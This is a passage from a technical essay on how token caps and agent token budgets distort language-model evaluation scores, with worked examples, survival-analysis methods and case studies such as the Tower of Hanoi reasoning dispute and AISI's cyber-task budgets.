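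The cap probably shortened these Norwegian answers and so exaggerated the 20 percent difference in words. It probably had little effect on the study's main finding, that English prompts produced Norwegian answers with 52 percent fewer words than English ones. The researchers warn that truncation may have affected this comparison too, but the two conditions had similar numbers of unfinished answers, 18 and 14.

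Missing final punctuation is also an imperfect sign of truncation. Claude gave 21 of the 110 answers that lacked it, although its English answers to English prompts averaged only 171 words and its cap was 2,000 tokens. Some of these may have ended with a list item that had no full stop.

### Experimental conditions that change length

Truncation rates can differ between conditions even when the model and language stay the same. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested whether a model solves competition mathematics better when its prompt includes a related problem. In a pilot with six conditions, 49.6 percent of the answers reached the cap. The rate was 38.6 percent without a related problem and 50 to 53 percent with one, so Rashid and Kellis discarded the pilot.

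In the condition that supplied the best possible match, the model scored 63.6 percent overall and 82.9 percent on the answers it finished. About 45 percent of the truncated answers must therefore have counted as correct, about 38 points below the rate for finished answers. If the cap caused all of that gap, and the gap were the same in every condition, the extra truncation would lower the score by about 4 to 5 points. That would make a related problem look harmful even if the problem had no effect on the model's ability.

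In a later run with 210 problems and a cap of 32,768 tokens, the model received either no related problem, a misleading one, or a good match with its solution. Truncation was almost the same in all three conditions, at 30.5 to 31.4 percent, and accuracy was between 67 and 70 percent. Equal truncation removed the pilot's bias, but the run still could not show whether related problems help with hard questions. On the 127 problems where the model finished in every condition, it scored 97.6 to 100 percent, which left almost no room for improvement. On most of the problems where help might have mattered, the model ran out of tokens.

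Truncation also differed between groups of questions. The model scored 80.0 percent on 30 problems from well-known competitions, with 26.7 percent of answers truncated, and 67.8 percent on the rest, with 31.1 percent truncated. Rashid and Kellis link the higher score to the lower truncation rate, but a 4.4-point difference in truncation cannot explain all of a 12-point gap in scores. Their counts imply that two truncated answers in the well-known group received credit because the right value appeared before the cutoff, which added almost 7 points to that group's score.

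A cap may affect only one combination of task and method. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) compares eight ways of giving a model memory of long medical dialogues. On one task, a 120-token limit cut off 86 to 88 percent of answers from two Claude models when they used the worst memory method. Four other tasks had almost no truncation. The limit may have made that method look worse on that task than it was.

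The rule for what happens after a cutoff can also favour one condition. *GVS5H* compares single model calls with a "manager" that organises the work over several calls. If a call reaches the cap, the manager starts a new round, but a single call fails if it has produced no valid code. Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8 percent with single calls and 92.4 percent with the manager. Single calls produced no code in 35 of 500 runs, which can account for at most 7 points of the difference. The cap may also have caused some of the runs that did contain code to fail.

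### How a low average can hide a large bias

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse to help users gain power or take it from others. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, only 0.44 percent of nearly 496,000 responses were truncated. But among the basic requests, which were sent in eight languages, the truncation rate was 0.14 percent in English and 5.37 percent in Swahili. Amazon's nova-2-lite reached the cap in 85.0 percent of its Swahili responses, and NVIDIA's nemotron-3.5-lightning in 24.7 percent.

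Those two models accounted for 843 of the 989 truncated Swahili responses. Without them, the Swahili truncation rate falls to 0.86 percent, and Martorell and colleagues left both out of their comparison of languages. Across all 24 models, excluding truncated responses only slightly lowered the average refusal rate for Swahili requests to take power from someone else, from 26.6 to 25.4 percent. But a Swahili refusal rate for nova-2-lite alone would be based mostly on unfinished responses.

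*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar concentration in tests of reasoning. The median truncation rate across models was low on each benchmark, but one model reached 85.9 percent on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

### Predicting the direction of the bias

The direction of the bias is easiest to predict when the cap cuts off only one side of the comparison and can change its score in only one way. If a response needs a final answer to count as correct, the truncated side scores too low. If the measure is length, that side's responses look shorter than they would have been. If the measure is whether a response ever contains a wrong-language line or a harmful instruction, the cap can hide some cases and make that side look better than it is. When the cap cuts off both sides, the direction depends on which side's score changes more, which can't be determined from the truncation rates alone.

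Cutting off responses can shift judgments of a whole response in either direction. In *PowerBench*, a judge model counted a response as a refusal if it contained no significant help. The table shows how often the judge recorded a refusal for requests to gain or take power.

| Language | Truncated responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 14% |
| Swahili | 56% | 17% |
| Chinese | 10% | 14% |

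The English figure for truncated responses comes from only 17 cases. A possible explanation for the difference is that many of the English and Swahili responses began repeating text before giving any help, while most of the Chinese responses gave some help first. More truncation would then make a model look more reluctant in Swahili and slightly more willing in Chinese.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) checks for bias in each model and category separately by multiplying the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished responses. The result reached 10 points in one case, where Qwen3-30B-A3B got stuck in endless loops of adding accent marks to its text.

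This product is the difference between the score for all responses and the score for finished ones. The paper treats it as an upper limit on how much truncation could have shifted the score, but the shift can be larger. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are truncated, and 60 percent of both the truncated and the finished responses pass. The product is then zero. But if all 20 truncated responses would have passed with more tokens, the score without truncation would be 68 percent, 8 points higher than the measured one.

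## How should unfinished responses be counted?

Suppose a model answers 100 test questions under a cap of 1,000 tokens. It finishes 60 responses, 57 right and 3 wrong, and the cap cuts off the other 40. An evaluator can score these results in at least three ways.

| Treatment of the 40 truncated responses | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 57 / 100 | 57% |
| Leave them out | 57 / 60 | 95% |
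| Assume nothing about them | 57 / 100 to 97 / 100 | 57% to 97% |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 57 percent figure estimates how often the model answers correctly within 1,000 tokens, which matters to anyone running it with that cap. The 95 percent figure estimates how often the model is correct when it finishes within 1,000 tokens.

Without a cap, the model would score at least 57 percent and at most 97 percent. Removing the cap would not change the 60 finished responses, and each of the other 40 would be either right or wrong. A response that never ends counts as wrong.

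### Why leaving them out favours easy questions

The 95 percent would hold for the whole test only if 38 of the 40 truncated responses were going to be right. That is unlikely, because hard questions tend to produce long responses. Suppose half of the 100 questions are easy and half are hard:

| Questions | Finished | Right | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 48 | 47 | 2 |
| 50 hard | 12 | 10 | 38 |

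Easy questions make up half of the test but four-fifths of the finished responses. An evaluator who knows which questions are hard can partly correct for this by averaging the two groups' accuracies, 97.9 and 83.3 percent, to get 90.6 percent. This is probably still too high, because the 12 hard questions the model finished are likely the easier ones in their group.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study tested ten open models on 2,787 competition problems from MATH, ten times each, with thinking off and a cap of 4,096 tokens. Only 3.42 percent of the 278,700 responses reached the cap. The table shows the six models with the most right answers on the 1,387 problems kept for evaluation. The middle two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of right, wrong and capped responses.

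| Model | Right, out of all responses | Right, out of finished responses | Reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94.8% | 98.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.7% | 98.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 91.6% | 98.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 97.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 88.2% | 0.9% |

Leaving out responses that hit the token limit moves Gemma4 31B from first place to fifth. Qwen3.5 35B takes the lead, although it answered correctly almost 6 percentage points less often than Gemma4 31B. Leaving out these responses helps a model when it runs out of tokens on problems it would otherwise have got wrong.

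Counting truncated responses as wrong can also make a comparison unfair when one side writes longer responses. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested whether a model solves mathematics problems better after reading four earlier attempts at them. With one reasoning model, 37 of 240 responses reached the token limit without an answer when the model solved the problems from scratch, and none did when it read the earlier attempts. Scoring those 37 as wrong could lower the from-scratch score by up to 15 percentage points and make the earlier attempts look more useful than they were.

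### How wide the bounds are

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on a score equals the truncation rate, which is 40 points in the example. The gap is smaller if, for some truncated responses, the text before the cutoff already determines the outcome. Suppose the evaluator is measuring whether a response ever contains a line in the wrong language, and 10 of the 40 truncated responses already do. Only the other 30 outcomes are unknown, so the gap shrinks to 30 points.

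*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds for a test of whether models correctly choose between acting on a request, asking a question first and proposing to relax a constraint. The open model GPT-OSS-120B was given 8,640 tasks, and 185 of its responses were still truncated after several rounds of retries. The tasks came in groups of six, and one measure gives credit only if all six decisions in a group are right.

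| Measure | Truncated counted as failures | Truncated left out | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Whole groups of six | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

For whole groups, excluding those with a truncated response gives a score above the upper bound, which is the score the model would have received if every missing answer had been right. Of the 144 groups with a truncated response, 120 also contained a wrong answer and so had already failed. Exclusion gives the higher score because it drops these 120 failures, which the upper bound counts.

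The truncated responses also came mostly from the harder part of the test, with 149 of the 185 in the largest of the three task sizes. Li and colleagues warn against treating the complete responses as an unbiased substitute for the full set.

Bounds on the difference between two scores are about twice as wide as bounds on a single score, because in the worst case all the truncated responses behind one score are right and all those behind the other are wrong. Opoku and Banahene compared original and reworded problems, and the 320-token cap cut off 25.3 percent of OLMo-2-7B's responses. The estimated difference was 1.5 points, with bounds of −24.5 and +25.8. They called such bounds too wide to settle anything.

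They also tried keeping only the 120 of 200 problems for which the model had finished every version. This changed the sign of the estimate, to −0.8 points. For two other models, the estimate moved by only 0.2 points, but this is only weakly reassuring because the excluded problems might have behaved differently. Rerunning the test with a higher token limit gave a much clearer answer.

### Reading an answer from the fragment

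A truncated response may already contain its answer. If a program finds a number in 15 of the 40 fragments and 9 of those numbers are correct, counting them raises the score from 57 to 66 percent. Some of that credit may be deserved, as in Verma's run at 256 tokens.

The program may also pick up a number that the model would have later rejected. Farmanfarmaian scored the same responses under two rules. One took the first valid answer in the text. The other took the last boxed answer. If there was none, it searched for other signs of a final answer, and if that failed, it used the last line. In a truncated response, the last line may be the middle of a calculation, so Farmanfarmaian reported truncated responses separately and based the main conclusions of this check on the responses that weren't truncated.

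When at least two of the four earlier attempts were right, showing the model their working as well as their answers seemed to raise accuracy by 16.1 points under the first-answer rule, but the gain was only 0.8 points under the final-answer rule. In 24 of the responses where the model had seen only the answers, the first-answer rule counted an intermediate value as the answer, although the model later boxed the correct one. This error is more likely in a truncated response, because the text that would have corrected the early value may be missing.

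A score that includes answers extracted from cut-off responses depends on both the model and the extraction program. It can underestimate what the model would have scored with more tokens, or overestimate it if the model would have abandoned a correct number.

### Letting the response finish

An evaluator can often obtain the missing outcomes by feeding each unfinished response back to the model and letting it continue. The cap does not affect the token probabilities, so a resumed response is as good as one written under a higher cap from the start, if the other settings stay the same.

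Suppose the evaluator continues the 40 unfinished responses up to 4,000 tokens, and 30 of them finish, 21 with a right answer. The model now has 78 right answers and 12 wrong ones, with 10 responses still unfinished. The bounds narrow from 57–97 percent to 78–88 percent.

If the software picks tokens at random, restarting a truncated response from the prompt may produce a shorter response. An evaluator who retries only the truncated responses under the same token limit, and keeps the attempts that finish, ends up with too many short responses. Retrying with a higher limit reduces this problem, and rerunning every question with the higher limit avoids it.

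Li and colleagues kept finished responses from earlier rounds and retried the rest, with limits of 2,048, 3,072 or 6,144 tokens. The final retries completed 515 of 577 responses. The researchers did not select responses for correctness, but they describe the results as coming from a staged procedure rather than a single run with one limit.

Opoku and Banahene reran the whole test and counted a rerun as adequate only if the cap cut off at most 1 percent of responses. SmolLM2-1.7B missed that target, with 12 of 600 responses cut off. Eleven of the 12 were responses to reworded problems, so even these few cutoffs were mostly on one side of the comparison.

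Rerunning a test with a higher token cap can show whether truncation caused missing answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines labels that mark how difficult problems are for a model in training. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the truncation rate from 9.6 to 3.2 percent. The share of responses without a readable answer fell by almost the same amount, from 9.8 to 3.3 percent, so truncation caused nearly all of those failures, not the program that reads the answers.

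Yet raising the cap changed which problems the labels selected no more than repeating the test did. The sets selected under the two caps shared 90 percent of their combined members, compared with 88 percent for two runs under the same cap. The paper does not extend this result from problem selection to the training runs, which used the shorter limit.

Resuming a response helps only when the token cap stopped it. In the tests by Twist and colleagues, many traces ended early because the model itself produced an end token. An evaluator should count such traces as finished responses without an answer.

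### Forcing a final answer

Another option is to close the unfinished reasoning trace with a short cue and ask for an immediate answer. If the model answers 24 of the 40 interrupted questions correctly, its score is 81 percent. This is the right score for a product that interrupts the model at 1,000 tokens and makes it answer.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) shows how accuracy depends on where reasoning is cut off. Researchers took reasoning traces averaging about 2,391 tokens, kept the first 75, 50 or 25 percent, and added a sentence in which the model states that it has enough information to answer. Accuracy fell almost not at all when they kept three-quarters of the trace. When they kept only a quarter, nearly half of the originally correct answers remained correct.

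Some wrong answers became right, and this happened more often with shorter traces. A forced answer can therefore be better or worse than the one the model would have reached by itself, so the score is not a bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

These researchers knew the full length of each trace and could cut it at a chosen fraction, but an evaluator with a capped trace doesn't know whether the model was a quarter of the way through, almost done or stuck in a loop. An unfinished trace can even make answers worse, as in the GSM8K test where Qwen3-8B answered better with no trace than with the first 256 tokens of one.

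### Estimating length when some responses are cut off

A truncated response has no final outcome, but its natural length is known to exceed the cap, so the length is called right-censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, can use such censored lengths. According to Jiang and colleagues, Nagpal applied it to the lengths of language model responses in 2025.

The method follows the responses token by token and asks, at each length, what share of those still running ends there. If *d* responses end at a certain length and *n* were still running just before it, a share of 1 − d/n continues. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated probability that a response is still unfinished after *t* tokens:

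S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

The product covers every length up to *t*. A truncated response counts in *n* until it reaches its cap, but it never counts as having ended.

For example, suppose the 100 responses came from two runs with similar questions, 50 with a cap of 500 tokens and 50 with a cap of 1,000. In each run, 20 responses finish within 500 tokens. The 500-token cap truncates the other 30. With the 1,000-token cap, 20 of the other 30 finish and 10 are truncated. The totals are still 60 finished and 40 truncated.

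By 500 tokens, 40 of 100 responses have finished, so S(500) is 0.6. After that only 30 remain under observation, and 20 of them finish:

S(1,000) = 0.6 × (1 − 20/30) = 0.2

An estimated 80 percent of responses would finish within 1,000 tokens. The simple share of finished responses, 60 percent, is too low because 30 responses were cut off before reaching that length. Leaving out the truncated responses would give 100 percent, which is too high.

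The calculation assumes that the 30 responses cut off at 500 tokens would have continued like the 30 in the other run. If the evaluator had used the lower cap for the harder questions, that assumption would fail and the estimate would be too optimistic.

When every response has the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at the cap is just the truncation rate. The method is useful when caps differ, for example when an evaluator pools several runs or when long prompts leave less of the context window for the response.

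### Right and wrong endings as competing events

To estimate accuracy as well as length, the evaluator has to distinguish responses that end with a right answer from those that end with a wrong one. Statisticians call these outcomes competing events because a response that ends one way cannot also end the other.

Applying Kaplan–Meier to right answers alone and treating wrong ones as censored would be a mistake, because it assumes that a response with a wrong answer was still running and might yet have ended with a right one. For a model that always finishes and is right half the time, the estimated share of right answers could climb towards 100 percent.

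Jiang and colleagues avoid this by coding each response as 1 if it finished with a right answer, 2 if it finished with a wrong one, and 0 if it reached the cap. They record its length as the natural length or the cap, whichever is smaller. A truncated response is coded 0 even if it contains a right answer.

Qwen3-8B's responses to one of their problems received all three codes. The task was to find the smallest odd prime that divides 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response gave that answer after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated a remainder, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third reached the cap of 4,096 tokens while still testing 43.

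The central quantity is the cause-specific hazard. For right answers, *h₁(t)* is the rate at which responses still running at token *t* finish there with a right answer. For wrong answers, *h₂(t)* is the corresponding rate. Treating length as continuous, the share still unfinished is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

and the share that has finished with each kind of answer is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du

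F₂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₂(u) du

At any cap, F₁ + F₂ + S = 1, because every response is right, wrong or unfinished. The share of finished responses, *F(b)* in earlier sections, is F₁ + F₂.

The example with two caps shows how this works. Suppose that 39 of the 40 responses that finish within 500 tokens are right, and that 18 of the 20 that finish later are right, which again makes 57 right and 3 wrong. For the second stretch, the estimate multiplies the 0.6 still unfinished by the share of the 30 observed responses that end each way:

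F₁(1,000) = 0.39 + 0.6 × 18/30 = 0.75

F₂(1,000) = 0.01 + 0.6 × 2/30 = 0.05

| Cap | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 1% | 60% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 5% | 20% | 93.8% |

The last column is F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), the score that leaves out truncated responses. This score falls as the cap rises, even though the model solves nearly twice as many problems, because the additional responses that finish are correct less often. F₁, which counts truncated responses as wrong, can never fall when the cap rises.

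### What Jiang, Fang and Yu found

Jiang and colleagues fitted hazards to half of their questions and tested the predictions on the other half. In the fit, a finished response contributes the probability of reaching its observed length and then ending as it did, while a truncated one contributes only the probability of reaching the cap. The hazards depend on the model, the position in the response, and ten numbers computed from the question's text, so the fitted model can make predictions for a question before any response exists.

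In all ten language models, the rate at which responses finished with a right answer peaked early and then declined. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4 31B, the rate of finishing with a wrong answer eventually became higher, so a response still unfinished at that point was more likely to end wrong than right. This supports the suspicion that finished responses are right more often than the unfinished ones would have been.

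Models also differed in how many of their failed responses had reached the cap. Of Qwen3.5 9B's 1,635 unsuccessful responses to the evaluation questions, 1,350 had reached it, compared with only 23 of Qwen2.5 14B's 3,064. A higher cap might improve Qwen3.5 9B's score considerably but could add at most 0.2 points to Qwen2.5 14B's.

The predictions had an average squared error 8.6 percent lower than those of a simple model that gives every question the same constant hazards. The researchers also used the predictions to choose a language model and a cap for each question. At the prices they assumed, this cost 53 percent less than sending every question to Gemma4 31B, and 96.4 percent of answers were right, compared with 97.3 percent for Gemma4 31B. A simpler method, which looked up similar questions, saved 44 percent with about the same accuracy. Most of the choices kept the full cap, so the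 savings are little evidence of the value of choosing caps.

Every response in this study had the same cap, so an evaluator can find F₁ for any *b* up to 4,096 by counting the right answers that finished within *b* tokens. The fitted model isn't needed for these overall scores, but it is useful for predicting results on new questions.

### Why the data are silent beyond the cap

In the single run with a cap of 1,000 tokens, all 40 truncated responses might have finished at token 1,001 with right answers, or all 40 might have repeated themselves forever. The recorded data would be identical either way, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two cases.

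Censoring methods have this limit too. Jiang and colleagues model only lengths up to the cap. An evaluator could fit a smooth curve to the finished lengths and extend it past 1,000 tokens, but the result would depend on the chosen shape. For instance, a curve that reaches zero would imply that every response eventually ends, which is false for runaway generations.

For the same reason, Gemma4 31B's lead at 4,096 tokens doesn't prove that it would lead with no cap. Qwen3.6 35B would overtake it if 345 of its 459 capped responses (75 percent) were correct when allowed to finish and none of Gemma's 44 were. Only longer runs could show whether Qwen3.6 35B reaches that rate.

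### Quick checks and their limits

The simplest check is to calculate the score twice, once counting truncated responses as wrong and once leaving them out. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested GPT-5 on binary addition with its reasoning on. Between 3 and 25 percent of its responses were truncated, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points for numbers of intermediate length.

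If unfinished responses count as wrong, excluding them can't raise the score by more than the truncation rate. If *a* is the accuracy among finished responses and *T* is the truncation rate, the score rises from (1 − T) × a to *a*, a gain of T × a. At least 58 percent of the responses must therefore have been truncated at the worst length, and the truncation rates of 3 to 25 percent are presumably averages over several lengths.

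Even so, the choice did not affect the study's conclusion. Altabaa and colleagues graded a task as easy or hard by whether a model could still solve it at the greatest length tested, and excluding truncated responses changed none of the grades. This is good evidence that the grades don't depend on how the researchers counted them, but weaker evidence about what GPT-5 would do with more tokens.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* uses a more formal version of this check. It multiplies the truncation rate by the pass-rate gap and flags a result if the product reaches 4 points. Of 36 combinations of nine models and four tests, 35 fell below that threshold.

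As the previous section showed, a low product doesn't rule out a large bias. On the test of refusing harmful requests, the cap cut off 14.0 percent of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses, and the pass rate was 12 points lower for truncated responses. The product of these two figures is 1.7 points, well under the threshold, but the final outcome of 14 percent of the responses may still be unknown.

A high value is more informative. When the researchers applied the check to five more models, eight of 20 combinations exceeded the threshold. Raising the limits for two reasoning models, correcting a fault in one scorer and rerunning one test reduced that number to three. On a test of whether models stick to a correct answer under pressure, a limit of 24,287 tokens cut Phi-4-reasoning-plus's truncation rate from 95.7 to 8.1 percent. But on a test of following precise instructions, 48.5 percent of its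 responses were still truncated, and their pass rate was 45 points lower than that of the rest. Multiplying the truncation rate by this gap gives 21.8 points, a clear sign that the limit was still too low.

### Matching the treatment to the question

| What the evaluator wants to know | Treatment |
|---|---|
| How often does the model give a right answer within this cap? | Count truncated responses as wrong |
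| How far can a user trust an answer that arrives within the cap? | Score finished responses only, and give the share that finished |
| What would the model score with no cap? | Resume the truncated responses, then give bounds for any still open |
| How well does the model answer when interrupted? | Force a final answer |
| How long are responses when caps differ? | Kaplan–Meier estimate, up to the highest cap |
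| How do right, wrong and unfinished shares change with the cap? | Competing events, up to the highest cap |

Counting truncated responses as wrong makes sense only when a missing answer is a failure. Measures such as the refusal rate have no clear equivalent, because a truncated response might have gone on to refuse or to help, and neither is an error in itself. Recording all 40 truncated responses as refusals would be as arbitrary as recording them all as help. The evaluator instead has to resume the responses or report the range of possible values.

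## What limit should an evaluation use, and what should it report?

The right limit depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A company choosing a model for a phone app may want to know how many questions it answers correctly within 1,000 tokens. In that case, a response that runs out of tokens has failed, because the user would get no answer. A government may instead want to know whether a model is able to break into computer networks. If the model runs out of tokens during that evaluation, this shows only that the test stopped too early, since an attacker could pay for more.

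A truncated response is a result for the company but a fault in the test for the government. A 2025 dispute over a set of puzzles shows how easily people confuse the two, and how they can blame a token limit for failures it did not cause.

### Puzzles whose solutions double in length

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder in small steps. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

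To move *N* disks, a player moves the *N* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has

M = 2^N − 1

moves. The models had to write out every move, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy was high for small towers and fell to almost zero at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although most of the limit was still unused. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

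Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came from limits on output. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the written solutions have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
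| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 or more disks, the full list of moves cannot fit within the token limit, so the score must be zero however capable the model is. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up 2 to 4 percent of the limit.

The models also need tokens for their reasoning. An earlier version of Lawsen's paper assumed that a model would write out the whole list again after every move. For M moves, that would take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M), or 5M(M + 1), tokens, which is 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven. Under that assumption, the limit would have stopped the models almost exactly where they failed. Readers pointed out that the models do not write like this, and Lawsen dropped the assumption.

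*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on up to eight disks with a cap of 30,000 tokens. Success still fell to almost zero, but no response reached the cap, so the cap can't have caused the collapse. The paper ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

The position of the errors also suggests that the token limit did not cause them, because a limit can cut off the end of a list of moves but can't make an earlier move wrong. In the Apple tests, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

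### Did the models choose to stop?

Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested instead that models stop early because they expect the list to be too long. In one replication, a model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Such a response ends with an end token, so it doesn't count as truncated, and a higher limit would not lengthen it. Stopping early could explain incomplete lists, but not wrong moves.

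Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested it by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position where the previous one ended, so no single response had to be long. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues had models make one move at a time through a program that kept track of the disks. Success collapsed with even fewer disks, and the models often went back and forth between the same positions.

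Lawsen also asked models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Several models did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, less than a sixtieth of what listing the moves would need. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result suggests that the models knew the method. However, writing down a method differs from carrying it out for 32,767 moves without error, and programs for this puzzle are so common that the models had probably seen many in training. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, performance still collapsed at about the same point.

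A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, it completes five disks 73 percent of the time (0.99³¹), seven disks 28 percent and eight disks 8 percent. Success falls steeply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested language models on a version with ten disks and found that accuracy fell as a mathematical model of accumulating random errors predicts. The paper presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

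The error rate per move must rise as the puzzle grows, though, because a constant rate would not produce a collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 95 percent of the puzzles, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66 percent with eight disks.

Models can produce longer solutions if the work is split across many responses. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 10 tokens per move, the solution would fill more than 160 responses of 64,000 tokens.

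The scores for up to eight disks therefore measure how reliably a model writes a long list of moves without a mistake, while the scores for 13 disks and more measured only the cap. If the first version of the Apple paper had given the truncation rate for each number of disks, readers could have immediately told these two kinds of scores apart.

A score of zero can come from an unsolvable puzzle as well as from the token cap or the model. The Apple tests, also disputed on this point, had counted as failures some versions of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

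### Token budgets for agents

An agent produces many responses in a row. Evaluators usually give it a token budget, which limits the total number of tokens it may use in a run. The run ends if the agent uses up this budget.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much this matters. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, argued that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in computer security. A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, ran models at a range of budgets in several fields. Some of its results were:

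| Test | Budgets compared | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million and 10 million tokens | about 25% higher performance |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million and 5 million | about 22% higher performance |
| Short security tasks | below and above 10 million | about 8% of tasks solved only above 10 million |
| The Last Ones, a simulated network attack | below and above 30 million | no model finished below 30 million |

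More tokens did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when it gets no such feedback.

Long tasks suffer most from a low budget. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. The comparison covered 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In both sets, tasks that took people longer needed more tokens. AISI describes the relationship as

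tokens ∝ (human time)^k

with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *k* is 1, a task that is ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and if *k* is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for week-long work. Those figures rise faster than the formula allows, since a 40-hour week is only 40 times as long as an hour, so they are a rough guide at best.

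A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers any estimate of how long a task a model can complete. AISI measures this with the 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models on its security tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

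The second figure is less certain than the first. AISI says the longest task in this set is 12 hours long, so a 14-hour horizon comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task. Even at 2.5 million tokens, the margins of error were wide because two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed nearly all of the longest tasks.

The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be, because newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in the time horizon was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, steep enough to double the horizon in about five-eighths of the time.

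There is still a case for the smaller budget. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new results with old ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the tasks no longer distinguish between them. It is fair to compare models at a fixed token budget, as long as nobody treats the score as the most a model can do.

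### When an evaluator says a model cannot do something

If an evaluator had tested The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens, every model would have failed. The evaluator could have correctly reported that no model finished within that budget, but not that no model could finish at all, because at least one succeeded with 30 million or more.

To claim that a model cannot do something, evaluators need evidence that more tokens would not help. The best evidence is that success stops rising as the token budget increases. If success is still rising, AISI calls the score a lower bound. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for a test by checking where a model stops reaching harder tasks. Even very large budgets may be below that minimum. When AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, performance was still improving at that limit.

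A flat curve is weaker evidence that more tokens would not help when every score on it is zero. If a task takes 30 million tokens to show any visible result, the score will be zero at budgets of 1, 3 and 10 million. Recording partial progress helps, because an agent that completes more stages of an attack with each increase in budget is probably limited by tokens, even if it never finishes.

An evaluation should also report the number of attempts along with the token budget. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate at that budget could still be as high as 26 percent, since a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5 percent of the time. An evaluator can also use ten million tokens for one long run, which gives the agent time to find and fix its mistakes, or for ten runs of a million each, which give it fresh starts.

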